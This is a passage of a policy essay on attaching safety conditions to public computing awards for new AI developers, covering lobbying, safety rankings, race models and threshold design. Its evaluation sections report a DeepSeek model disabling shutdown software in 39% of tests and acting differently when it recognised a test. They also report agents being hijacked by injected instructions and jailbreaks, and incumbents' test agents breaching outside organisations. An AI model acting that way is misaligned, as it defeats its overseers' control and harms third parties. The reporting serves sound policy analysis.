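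If OpenAI supported the bill, that would be weak evidence that it planned to keep entrants out, because OpenAI is easily big enough for the top tier and would face the heaviest duties. Most entrants would face none of those duties. Anthropic had not publicly backed any specific bill in Congress by mid-October, according to the Bulgarian news report *Риск за $1 млрд. и животът на 50 души* (2026), which relies on Politico.

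LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that Obernolte introduced the bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026 and that it went to two House committees the same day. Congress had still not passed any AI law when members left to campaign for the November elections.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic was privately offering lawmakers its own draft AI safety bill. The company confirmed this and said the draft put its June framework into legal language, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Developers would have to test their models, publish the results and let independent evaluators examine them. The government could block only models that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, and the Commerce Department would first have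 to persuade a federal judge.

David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked the draft the next day. He had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in 2025, and this time he objected to the draft's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. He wrote that the draft "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage startups, as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

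Sacks's argument does not hold if the draft follows the June framework. Under that framework, the rules would apply only to a developer that passed the computing threshold and also had more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual research spending. Cheaper computing will bring many more startups above 10²⁵ operations, as Sacks implies, but it will not give them $500 million in revenue. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary from November, describes these financial limits as part of the framework but does not say whether the draft repeats them. They are the first thing to check in any version that reaches Congress, because Sacks would have a strong case without them.

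His word "eventually" does point to a real problem for successful entrants. A company whose AI revenue grows from $400 million to $600 million would take on the full set of duties while still much smaller than the leaders. But by then it could afford them much more easily. The modest package priced earlier would cost up to $4 million in the first year, less than 1% of the company's revenue.

Many people who want stronger AI rules made the opposite complaint. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), argued that Anthropic seemed to worry more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government could enforce them against everyone. He objected to the weak enforcement and the loss of state laws. He also quoted Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the draft "pretty reasonable" but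 weaker than the FRONTIER Act on new regulations and emergency shutdowns.

Bullock offered a more generous explanation for the weaker powers, which is that someone who takes safety seriously might still not trust the president to use stronger ones responsibly against a company he dislikes. Anthropic had recently experienced this kind of power when US export controls forced it to cut off access to two of its models on 12 June. It restored access on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Requiring a judge's approval would protect Anthropic from similar action under this law, but it would protect an entrant just as much.

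Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduced that the company would revise the preemption language to leave states a larger role. He also said that the company had taken the injury and damage figures directly from California law and that it might be time to reconsider them. Mowshowitz still considered the draft weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act.

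The draft's results on the other tests are mixed. Anthropic already publishes a safety framework and reports on its models, so a duty to publish them would add little to its costs. Letting a court halt a model that Anthropic uses internally goes further, because it would give an outsider power over the company's own work. The June framework recommends paying evaluators from government money or a shared fund, while the draft would allow each developer to pay its own evaluators, which is harder on a smaller covered company.

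Baker Botts described the text in November as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have written another.

### Large companies that lobby against regulation

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed or criticised SB-1047, the vetoed California AI safety bill, as did the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. This suggests that safety rules don't reliably protect incumbents, since most incumbents should support rules that do. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so its direct burden would have fallen on the largest developers and perhaps a few rich entrants. Anthropic asked for amendments that weakened the bill and then said that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

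Opponents of regulation have also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI laws, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to reporting quoted by Mowshowitz, Meta put $65 million into its own political effort for the 2026 elections and later got $25 million back.

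These opponents often argue that regulation would hurt startups. They may be right about a particular bill, but they have financial interests too. A fund that invests in AI startups profits if those companies avoid the cost of compliance, and Meta itself would have to pay for audits and tests. The case for exempting startups is not a reason to exempt Meta, so it is worth checking whether an opponent wants a higher threshold or no rule at all.

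Incumbents can also disagree about safety rules because their businesses differ, even if they care equally about disasters. A developer that already tests its models and sells to cautious corporate customers loses little from a duty to test. A developer that gives its model weights away would lose much more from a rule requiring it to protect them.

Mother Jones reported in October that Anthropic had spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. That shows how much Anthropic wants to influence the law, but the thresholds and duties it asks for are better evidence of what it wants the law to do.

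There is little public evidence that incumbents are pushing safety rules on small developers, who are mostly exempt under the detailed proposals from 2025 and 2026. There is better evidence that incumbents want rules that are convenient for themselves, with modest duties, limits on enforcement and fewer state laws. Such rules can make the public less safe without making it harder for new developers to compete. Incumbents may lobby differently in private, as OpenAI did in Brussels, and a rule can create a barrier by accident, so the text of each proposal still needs checking.

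### Lobbying over conditions on public support

All of these proposals are mandates, so they are only indirect evidence of how incumbents would approach conditions on public support. An incumbent's support for a mandate should not count as lobbying for such conditions.

An incumbent usually has less to gain from conditions than from a mandate, especially if the award is small. It has more reason to lobby for conditions when the award is large and it can apply too, as with federal land for data centres. An incumbent with a big security staff might then ask the government to require a level of security that only it can reach.

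An incumbent might also lobby for the public support itself. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic spent at least $90,000 in the past year lobbying in California for policies that favour building data centres. Such policies can make land and permits easier to get for anyone with the money to build. A company that wants more public help for its own projects has a reason to keep the safety conditions light, whereas the charge that incumbents use safety rules to keep rivals out predicts that it would lobby for strict ones.

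Two upcoming decisions will be better tests. Korea's science ministry will decide how to score the next stage of its programme, and the CalCompute consortium will decide what terms to recommend. Officials in both places could publish every submission they receive and disclose who paid for it. If an incumbent recommends a condition, officials should ask how much it would cost the smallest serious applicant and whether the incumbent already meets it. If the incumbent asks for a specific evaluator or security certificate, they should also find out whether it has a financial interest in either.

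## Whether a poorly secured newcomer adds to the danger

Defenders of safety conditions could be right even if every company that agrees with them stands to gain from the conditions. Their argument holds only if entrants are less safe than incumbents and entrants' models are capable enough for the difference to matter. The evidence that entrants are less safe is fairly good, although much of it concerns a few Chinese companies. What malicious users could do with entrants' models changes every few months.

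### How entrants compare with incumbents

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F, with a C worth 2.0 points and a D worth 1.0. The table also includes the overall scores from the previous edition (2025).

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | "Current harms" grade, July 2026 |
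|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D- |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | C- |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | D- |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | F |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all incumbents, averaged 2.32 in July. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral, which most resemble entrants, averaged 0.56.

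Lack of money can't fully explain poor safety. xAI runs some of the largest AI data centres in the world and still got an F overall, and the index found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. Alibaba is also a very large company. Some developers neglect safety because they don't think it matters much, and making safety conditions cheaper to meet won't change their minds.

Part of the gap comes from the ten of 37 indicators that concern sharing information, including whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not return the questionnaire. The "current harms" grade depends more on how models behave in safety tests. On that grade, Z.ai and Alibaba were only one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and ahead of Meta. Mistral failed on current harms too, so missing documents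 don't explain its last place.

The lower-ranked companies also seem to be falling further behind. DeepSeek and xAI each lost about half a point between the two editions, while the top three barely moved. But the July edition added indicators on military use and major safety incidents, and the panel gained a member, so these changes in method may explain some of the drop.

A more serious gap for anyone judging security conditions is that the index doesn't measure how much companies spend on protecting their model weights. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess this spending because companies rarely disclose it. A company could therefore get an A for safety even if its weights were poorly protected.

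### Government tests of DeepSeek and Kimi

In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. In one set of tests, agents encountered malicious instructions designed to divert them from the user's task. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to obey than those running on US frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

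CAISI also made openly malicious requests, using a common technique for getting round a model's safeguards. The same DeepSeek model responded to 94% of them, compared with 8% for the US models.

Those differences are very large, but CAISI has a political interest in finding them. Its job includes assessing what the government calls "adversary AI", and the commerce secretary presented the results as proof of American dominance. The results are also more than a year old.

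Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety company, has since run 34 tests on a DeepSeek model released in October 2026 and found it safer than earlier versions of DeepSeek V4 in several respects, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. When warned that it was about to be shut down, the model still disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. When told to allow the shutdown, it disabled the software in only 2%. The model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in ordinary use.

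*Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, in the Chinese state-run Global Times, also reports that DeepSeek's model approached or matched leading closed models in several areas. A state newspaper has reasons to favor DeepSeek, but Fangcun says it took no money, free computing or private access from the company. If the improvement is real, officials should test an entrant's current model rather than rely on the reputation of its last one.

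In December 2025 CAISI published test results for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model made by the Chinese startup Moonshot AI. The results covered capability and censorship but not agent hijacking or attempts to get around safeguards, so they don't show whether Moonshot is careless.

In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American institutes found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. The institutes also tested US models, but switched off those models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The test therefore shows that K3's safeguards were weak, but not how they compare with those of other models.

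Published safety results are also scarce. The research firm SemiAnalysis found them for 31 of the 857 models, or 3.6%, that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021, and only nine models had results by launch day (The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*). The firm gave no matching figure for US developers, and companies may have tested privately. Counting every release also gives a minor variant the same weight as a flagship. The more informative finding is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

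Most of this evidence comes from China, where developers face different laws than startups in London or Seoul do. It supports a presumption that an entrant will be weaker on safety, but an entrant should be able to overturn that presumption by showing its own results.

### How much a less capable model can do

A careless developer with a weak model is not very dangerous. UK AISI and CAISI tested models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best US models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two best models in earlier tests had completed it in six and seven. In another set of 41 tasks, K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the best US models did so in 20 tasks on average.

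The network had no active defenders, so these results overstate what K3 could do against a well-run company. The institutes still concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once it had access to the network.

CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the best US models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. A developer that far behind can offer roughly what the leaders offered eight months ago, perhaps without their safeguards. If it also publishes the weights, as Moonshot planned to do with K3, it can't withdraw the model when someone misuses it.

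A thief gains almost nothing by stealing an entrant's model if anybody can already download one that is at least as good. The danger from poor security therefore grows sharply once the entrant's model is better than the best open models, which may happen during the award period if the award works.

### Break-ins by incumbents' own agents

The experts who graded the companies in the index used evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, so their grades do not reflect events in the following weeks.

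OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. METR found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, one of them internal, had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests went back to April. In September, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal, according to The Indian Express.

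These incidents are strong evidence that incumbents need watching as well as newcomers. OpenAI and Anthropic have far larger safety teams than any startup, and they came first and second in the index. A government that writes an incumbent's procedures into its conditions may be requiring procedures that failed.

They don't prove that incumbents are more dangerous than entrants, either. An incumbent runs more agents on more tests, so it has more chances for something to go wrong, and its agents are better at hacking. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and browser. The same lapse with a model like K3 would probably have done less damage.

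An entrant might also have had a similar incident without anybody noticing. OpenAI took a week to connect the attack to its own agents, and Anthropic's July disclosure covered tests dating from April. A company with thirty employees and one security specialist could easily miss a small breach. So the lack of a well-known break-in by a startup's agents is weak evidence that startups are careful.

So nobody can reliably estimate either group's failure rate from the record. The calculations below use invented rates to show how the danger depends on the kind of threat.

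### When one failure is enough

One developer's failure is enough to cause some disasters. If thieves steal one developer's model weights and use the model for serious attacks, other developers' security doesn't prevent the harm. The same applies if one model gives real help to someone building a biological weapon, or if one developer loses control of an agent that can do great damage.

Suppose four developers each have a 1% chance of causing such a disaster in a year, and their failures are independent. The chance that none of them does is 0.99⁴, or about 96.1%. The table shows what a fifth developer adds.

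| Developers | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Four at 1% each | 3.9% | 33.1% |
| Four at 1%, plus a fifth at 1% | 4.9% | 39.5% |
| Four at 1%, plus a fifth at 5% | 8.7% | 59.9% |

One careless newcomer more than doubles the yearly risk. If a condition cut the newcomer's risk from 5% to 1%, the total would fall by 3.8 percentage points. Conditions costing $4 million a year, roughly the first-year price of the modest package, would then pay for themselves if the disaster did more than about $100 million of damage. This assumes the package would reduce the risk that much, and nobody has measured whether it does.

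But the fifth developer adds risk even if it is as careful as the others. Against this kind of threat, it is safest to have as few developers as possible. Anyone who defends conditions with the weak-link argument needs a separate reason to fund an entrant, such as competition or national independence, because the argument alone counts against the programme itself.

The results also depend heavily on the incumbents' own risk, and after the incidents of 2026, 1% may be too low an estimate. If the four incumbents and the entrant each had a 5% risk, the total would be 22.6%. Reducing the entrant's risk to 1% would lower the total to 19.4%. Reducing each incumbent's risk by just one point, to 4%, while the entrant stayed at 5%, would lower it to 19.3%, but requiring the incumbents to do this would take a mandate.

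The sums in the table probably don't give the right risk of theft, because thieves choose their targets. Suppose one gang can make a single attempt a year, with a 1% chance of success against an incumbent and a 5% chance against a careless entrant. If the entrant's model is as valuable as the incumbents' models, the gang will attack the entrant, and the risk rises from 1% to 5%. An entrant as secure as the incumbents would add nothing to the risk. A security condition therefore reduces the risk by more than the simple sum suggests, but only if the entrant's model is worth stealing.

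Many everyday harms depend on how many people use a model. If an entrant's model gives bad medical advice twice as often as its rivals' and takes a tenth of their customers, the total amount of bad advice rises by about 10%. A newcomer with few users can do little harm of this kind, so there's a good case for giving it less demanding safety conditions.

### When every model has to fail

Other disasters happen only if all the models fail together. A hospital that can switch providers is in trouble only when every provider is down or giving wrong answers. A software company that checks its code with several models will miss a flaw only if every model misses it.

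Suppose four developers' models share a flaw that has a 1% chance of causing them all to fail in a year. A fifth model, built differently, has a 20% chance of failing for unrelated reasons. The chance that all five fail together is 1% times 20%, or 0.2%. Adding the fifth developer therefore cuts the risk of all the models failing together by four-fifths, even though its model looks very unsafe by itself.

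If the fifth developer shared the flaw, it would cut the risk by nothing at all, however careful it was in every other respect.

The benefit also depends on whether customers can use the fifth model when the others fail. If the hospital has no contract with the entrant, or the entrant has too few chips to take on the extra work, the hospital gains nothing from the fifth model still working. A small entrant might keep a few critical services running, but it couldn't quickly replace four incumbents.

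A government should be suspicious when a programme's supporters use diversity to excuse poor security. An extra model may protect against a breakdown shared by the others, but securing its weights doesn't reduce that benefit, because it doesn't make the model more like its rivals.

### How the same conditions can produce the same flaws

Some safety conditions could make models more alike. If every recipient has to pass the same test, each will train its model to do well on it, and all of them may miss a danger that the test leaves out. A rule that names a particular filter, safety dataset or evaluator can have the same effect.

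In the previous example, the fifth model failed independently 20% of the time and did not share the others' flaw. In a variant of that example, a condition makes the entrant use the incumbents' safety method, which cuts its own failure rate from 20% to 5% but gives it a 50% chance of having their flaw too.

The chance that at least one developer fails drops from 20.8% to about 6%, a large improvement if one failure is enough to cause the harm. The chance that all five fail together rises from 0.2% to about 0.5%, because when the others fail together, the entrant also fails half the time. Whether this condition is a good idea depends on whether the government worries more about a single failure or about all five developers failing together.

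For most large-scale threats to life, one failure seems to be enough, so I would accept some loss of diversity for a large improvement in safety. The trade-off is worse if the condition improves safety only slightly, or if the entrant is mainly meant as a backup.

Security conditions usually carry less of this risk than conditions on how a developer trains its model. For example, logging every copy of the weights doesn't affect what the model knows. But while sharing one secure data centre saves money, it also means several entrants could lose their weights in the same break-in.

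Even without safety conditions, entrants can also pick up incumbents' flaws through distillation, which means training on the outputs of a stronger model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible explanation for K3's weakness at hacking. A funding agency that wants diversity should ask where the training data came from before it worries about the effect of its own tests.

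Conditions can also backfire when they apply to entrants that adapt another company's model. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study one company that builds a general model and another that adapts it for a particular use. They show that a weak safety rule on the adapter alone can make the finished product less safe, because the builder leaves the safety work to the adapter.

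Invented figures can illustrate their simplest version. Each unit of safety in the finished product brings in revenue of 2, which the two companies split equally. Each company pays half the square of the safety it adds. Without a rule, each adds one unit, so the product has two.

Now a rule requires the adapter to deliver at least 1.6 units of safety. If the builder adds nothing and leaves the work to the adapter, it earns 1.6, more than the 1.5 it would earn by adding its usual unit. The builder therefore adds nothing, and safety falls from 2 to 1.6. The adapter still makes a small profit, so it stays in the market. Laufer and colleagues find that suitable rules on both companies can prevent this.

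The result holds only if the builder cares what one adapter does. The builder of a popular base model has thousands of users, and it won't cut its safety budget because one of them accepted a British grant. The effect would be more plausible if a government imposed the same condition on most of a builder's users.

### Whether more developers make a race more dangerous

The entrant may also change how the incumbents behave, a possibility left out so far. Vipra and Korinek point out that developers in a concentrated market may take more account of safety risks, since competition can push them to release products sooner and spend less on safety research. If so, an entrant could raise the risk even if it never has an accident itself.

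*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race, but when it is small, a team can win by taking fewer safety precautions. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind if a rival succeeds, to 1, where it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

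The calculation is simplest when no team knows any team's skill, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to the team, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. The team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it runs an extra risk ε of disaster, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*). If μ/(*en*) is greater than 1, every team chooses full safety.

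With more teams in the race, each is less likely to win. Each therefore has less to lose by making its own victory dangerous, so they all take more risks.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the chance of disaster when teams know only their own skill and when they know everyone's. Putting *e* = 0.5 into their formulas gives the following results.

| What each team knows | Four teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Four teams, μ = 6 | Five teams, μ = 6 |
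|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 50% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own skill | 68% | 72% | 0.60% | 0.52% |
| Everyone's skill | 61% | 67% | 15% | 19% |

A fifth team usually increases the danger, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill level. In that case only the unskilled teams take risks, and the more teams there are, the less likely an unskilled one is to win.

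Frontier AI looks more like the bottom row, since public tests and leaderboards show developers roughly how their rivals are doing. In that case the winner's safety depends only on its lead over the runner-up. It can be careful if the lead is big, but if the lead is small it has to cut corners so that the runner-up can't overtake it by doing the same.

An entrant affects the winner's safety if it becomes a close second, but not if it never gets close to the two leaders. Many public support programmes aim to produce a close second, so the racing danger is greatest when they succeed.

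A safety condition might reduce that danger. If the entrant is in second place and its award forbids it to cut corners on safety, the leader needn't fear being overtaken by a reckless entrant. The leader can then be careful too, unless the third team is close behind and free to take risks. Armstrong and colleagues don't consider such a condition, but this result follows from their model of the race. This is a better argument for conditions than the usual one, because an entrant's restraint could make an incumbent safer.

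This analysis assumes a single race in which only the winner can cause a disaster. In reality, developers release models every few months, several of them earn money at once, and a loser's weights can still be stolen. The percentages are useless as forecasts, but the formulas help explain why a close competitor could be more dangerous than a distant one.

### Why subsidising a careful developer can reduce safety

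*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies public computing directly. In its model, developers buy computing and divide it between making their AI perform better and making it safer. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. Each developer wants to win but is also harmed if there is a disaster.

Two formulas describe what the computing buys:

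- performance: *p* = *B* × (computing spent on performance)^β
- safety: *s* = *A* × (computing spent on safety)^α × *p*^(−θ)

Here *s* is the odds against a disaster, so *s* = 19 means a 95% chance of safety. *A* and *B* describe how productive a developer is, and α and β describe how quickly extra computing improves results. The most important number is θ. When it is high, a more capable model is much harder to make safe.

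Jensen and colleagues calculate the danger under two assumptions, that any developer can cause a disaster or that only the winner can. For two developers with safety of 95% and 99% and equal chances of winning, the chance of avoiding a disaster is 0.95 times 0.99, or 94%, if either can cause one. If only the winner can, it is the average of the two safety levels, 97%.

In the first case analysed, identical developers all pay the same price for computing, and making it cheaper reduces safety if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer doubles its spending on both performance and safety. If θ is 2, the odds of safety fall by about 29%, because the extra performance adds more danger than the extra safety spending removes. If θ is 0.5, the odds rise by about 19%. Whether giving computing to everybody helps or harms safety therefore depends on whether θ exceeds α/β,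 which nobody has established.

A government can also subsidise just one developer. If the subsidy is large enough, a disaster becomes extremely unlikely whichever developer receives it, because the others can no longer compete and the subsidised developer can spend its cheap computing on safety. This works only if the prize for winning is fixed, so that the developer gains nothing from better performance once it has beaten its rivals. Such a subsidy would also create the kind of dominant developer that these programmes are supposed to prevent.

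Smaller subsidies are more realistic, but their effects on safety are less reassuring. Jensen and colleagues examine a case where one developer is twice as productive as the other and the government halves the price for one of them. If θ is fairly high, it is safer to help the more productive developer, which will often be the incumbent, because helping the weaker one narrows the gap and leads both to cut corners on safety. If θ is higher still, subsidising neither is safest.

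If θ is low and each developer can cause a disaster, it is safer to help the weaker one, because subsidizing the stronger one widens the gap and pushes the weaker one to neglect safety in order to keep up. An entrant with a poor model could therefore be the right or the wrong company to support, however sincere it is about safety.

Jensen and colleagues find that a government's support for the more careful of two developers is reliably the safer choice only if the difference between them is very large and only the winner can cause a disaster. In their comparison, the careful developer thinks safety is hard to achieve, while the careless one thinks it is easy. When the two differ only somewhat, it can be safer to give the same subsidy to the careless one.

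The rival's reaction explains this result. When the careful developer gets subsidized computing, the careless one falls behind and cuts its safety spending to catch up. The careful developer may spend more on safety, but not enough to offset that cut. If the careless developer gets the subsidy instead, it takes the lead and has less reason to cut safety spending. The careful one falls behind, but it is more reluctant to catch up by spending less on safety.

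Jensen and colleagues explain this reaction most fully for developers that differ in how bad they think a disaster would be. There, too, the result depends on the other numbers, and sometimes the careful developer is the better choice. Choosing a slightly more careful entrant therefore does not guarantee a safer market, but this is not a reason for governments to seek out careless applicants.

Several assumptions limit how well this analysis applies to real programmes. It assumes that developers can't enter or leave the competition, although most awards exist to help new ones enter. It also assumes that developers buy only computing, know one another's beliefs, and don't value safety for its own sake. The main results come from many numerical examples solved by computer, mostly with two developers, rather than from mathematical proofs.

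Most importantly, these subsidies have no conditions, so a recipient can use its discounted computing however it likes. Jensen and colleagues suggest future research on contracts in which a developer promises a certain level of safety in return for a discount. Such a contract could stop the entrant from neglecting safety after it got the award, but it would not bind a rival that had refused public support and was trying to catch up.

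## Writing conditions that small developers can meet

A government that offers computing in exchange for safety commitments must first decide which duties apply to which recipients. One round of awards may include a company training a frontier model and another adapting a small open model. A single list of duties will be too weak for the first or too heavy for the second, so governments usually set a threshold to determine which duties apply.

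*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) gives four tests for a good threshold: it should track risk, be easy to measure, be hard to game and not cover too many developers. The paper is about companies that modify other developers' models, but the tests work just as well for public support. None of the thresholds usually proposed passes all four.

### Choosing a threshold

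Training computation is useful as a threshold because officials can know it in advance. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to approve frontier models much as the US certifies aircraft, calls it the most effective filter available before training starts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, so a high threshold burdens very few companies.

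But a computing threshold becomes less useful over time. *Certified Safe* cites a forecast that a model with the abilities implied by 10²⁶ operations, which cost more than $150 million to train in 2024, would cost $1 million by 2028. Officials then have a reason to lower the threshold, because better methods let dangerous models fall below it, and a reason to raise it, because cheaper chips push more small companies above it.

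Developers can also improve a model without much extra training, for example by letting it run longer on each question. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing computing threshold imposes a duty based on the computing used to run a model. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics although it was almost certainly too small to meet the threshold in SB-1047.

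*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the EU, the US and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures for how much computing they use. A public computing programme can meter use of its own machines instead, but it can't measure what a recipient trains elsewhere.

Andreessen Horowitz prefers thresholds based on revenue. Writing for the firm, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argue in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* that several developers now often build a model together, so nobody can say what it cost. In their example, the final training run of a DeepSeek model built on Meta's Llama probably cost less than $1,000, but all the research behind it at both companies cost closer to $1 billion. Revenue is much easier to establish, and a company that has it can pay lawyers and auditors.

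The firm prefers very high limits. Appenzeller and Perault reject a $5 million limit from Colorado as too low and write more favourably about a $100 billion limit from Texas. The Texas limit is 60 times the annual rate at which the FRONTIER Act's top tier begins, so it could exempt incumbents as well as startups.

A revenue limit also measures ability to pay rather than danger. An entrant could raise $800 million from investors, train a model for two years and finish with no revenue. That model might be able to give a criminal gang serious help with cyberattacks, and a thief could copy its weights the day training ends. Almost every entrant in a public support programme has little revenue, so a revenue limit would exempt most of the companies the programme funds from the safety conditions. If those companies can't afford to meet the conditions, the government can cover the cost.

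A threshold based on research and development spending would cover the entrant with $800 million if it were low enough. In the Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large developers as firms instead of regulating particular models. Their illustrative threshold is $1 billion a year in research and development spending. Companies change more slowly than models, so the threshold should need fewer updates. Rules for whole firms can also address risks that aren't tied to a single model, such as a leaked training method or an employee who sabotages the safety systems.

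A developer might split its spending among several companies to stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to look through such arrangements, and that too few firms work at the frontier for one to do this unnoticed. They admit they have no very good answer for the case where models well behind the frontier become dangerous.

A $1 billion limit is far too high for public support. Korea spends less than $30 million on chips for one team in six months. A programme should also count free computing at its market price. Otherwise, a developer could receive a large award and still fall below the limit.

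A model's capabilities in tests are the closest measure of its danger. But Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if bad test results bring new duties, developers have a reason not to look for bad results. A programme can reduce this problem by setting test dates in the agreement and having someone other than the developer run the tests.

| Threshold | Tracks danger? | Easy to measure? | Hard to game? | Spares low-risk developers? |
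|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Less each year | Yes, on public machines | Partly | Less each year |
| Revenue | No | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Research spending | Partly | Mostly | Partly | Mostly |
| Tested capability | Best of the four | No | Only if outsiders run the tests | Yes |

A sensible programme would use two of these together. Computing use would determine who has to take a short capability test, and the result would determine their duties. A startup that adapts a small open model on a few chips for a week would not have to take the test. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that small startups unable to get through even a basic audit might not launch their products, so a simple first screen is worth having. This screen could miss the occasional dangerous small project, such as one that trains a model on data about viruses. The agreement can therefore name a few subjects that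 require a test at any size.

### When the duties begin

Officials can require full compliance when companies apply for chips. Every recipient is then secure from the first day, and officials don't have to enforce promises later. But entrants have to pay for compliance before they know whether they will win support, as newcomers do under CMMC, and those that are turned down don't get their money back. As a result, the only applicants will probably be companies that already meet the conditions, most of them incumbents.

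If the safety duties begin with the award, only the winners pay for them. Applicants submit a plan and a budget, and the agreement sets a date for carrying them out. This can still be wasteful, because an entrant may pay for a security team a year before it has a model worth stealing. The more common danger is that security work falls behind schedule. For example, an entrant may receive its chips in the first week but not have a security manager until the sixth month, when nobody wants to stop the training. The government can prevent this by providing a small number of chips at first and the rest once the security works.

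An award can also phase in its duties as the model is developed. *Certified Safe* describes a scheme in which the developer reports its planned model, the abilities it expects and its security before training starts. The developer and the regulator agree on tests during training, and the developer has to pass them before release. The scheme is mandatory, and the regulator can forbid both training and release, but an award could use the same stages without requiring a licence.

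This saves an entrant money when it has the least, but the protection may come too late. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect dangerous abilities to emerge during training, which is also when they are hardest to identify. Suppose an entrant tests its model every three months and needs another three months to hire security staff and install equipment. The model could be dangerous for almost six months before it has proper protection. The duties should therefore start at a capability level about six months of progress below the dangerous one. Nobody can forecast progress that precisely, so the margin should be generous.

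Staged payment helps to enforce any of these schedules, because a government that pays the whole award upfront has nothing left to withhold. Mitch and colleagues found that voluntary American security schemes often rely on withdrawing a benefit, such as a contract or a licence.

Instalments create a new uncertainty for the entrant. It can't plan a long training run if it might lose the chips halfway through, and its investors will notice that risk. Officials may also find it hard to use the power to withhold support well. They may want their national champion to succeed and so never stop an instalment, or they may stop one over a missing form.

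Most of the schemes that Mitch and colleagues studied reserved punishment for serious, repeated or deliberate failures. Companies with lesser faults usually got a repair plan with deadlines. An award could work the same way, letting the entrant keep using the chips while it fixes small problems. For a serious problem, the government could withhold the next instalment instead of cutting off the current one.

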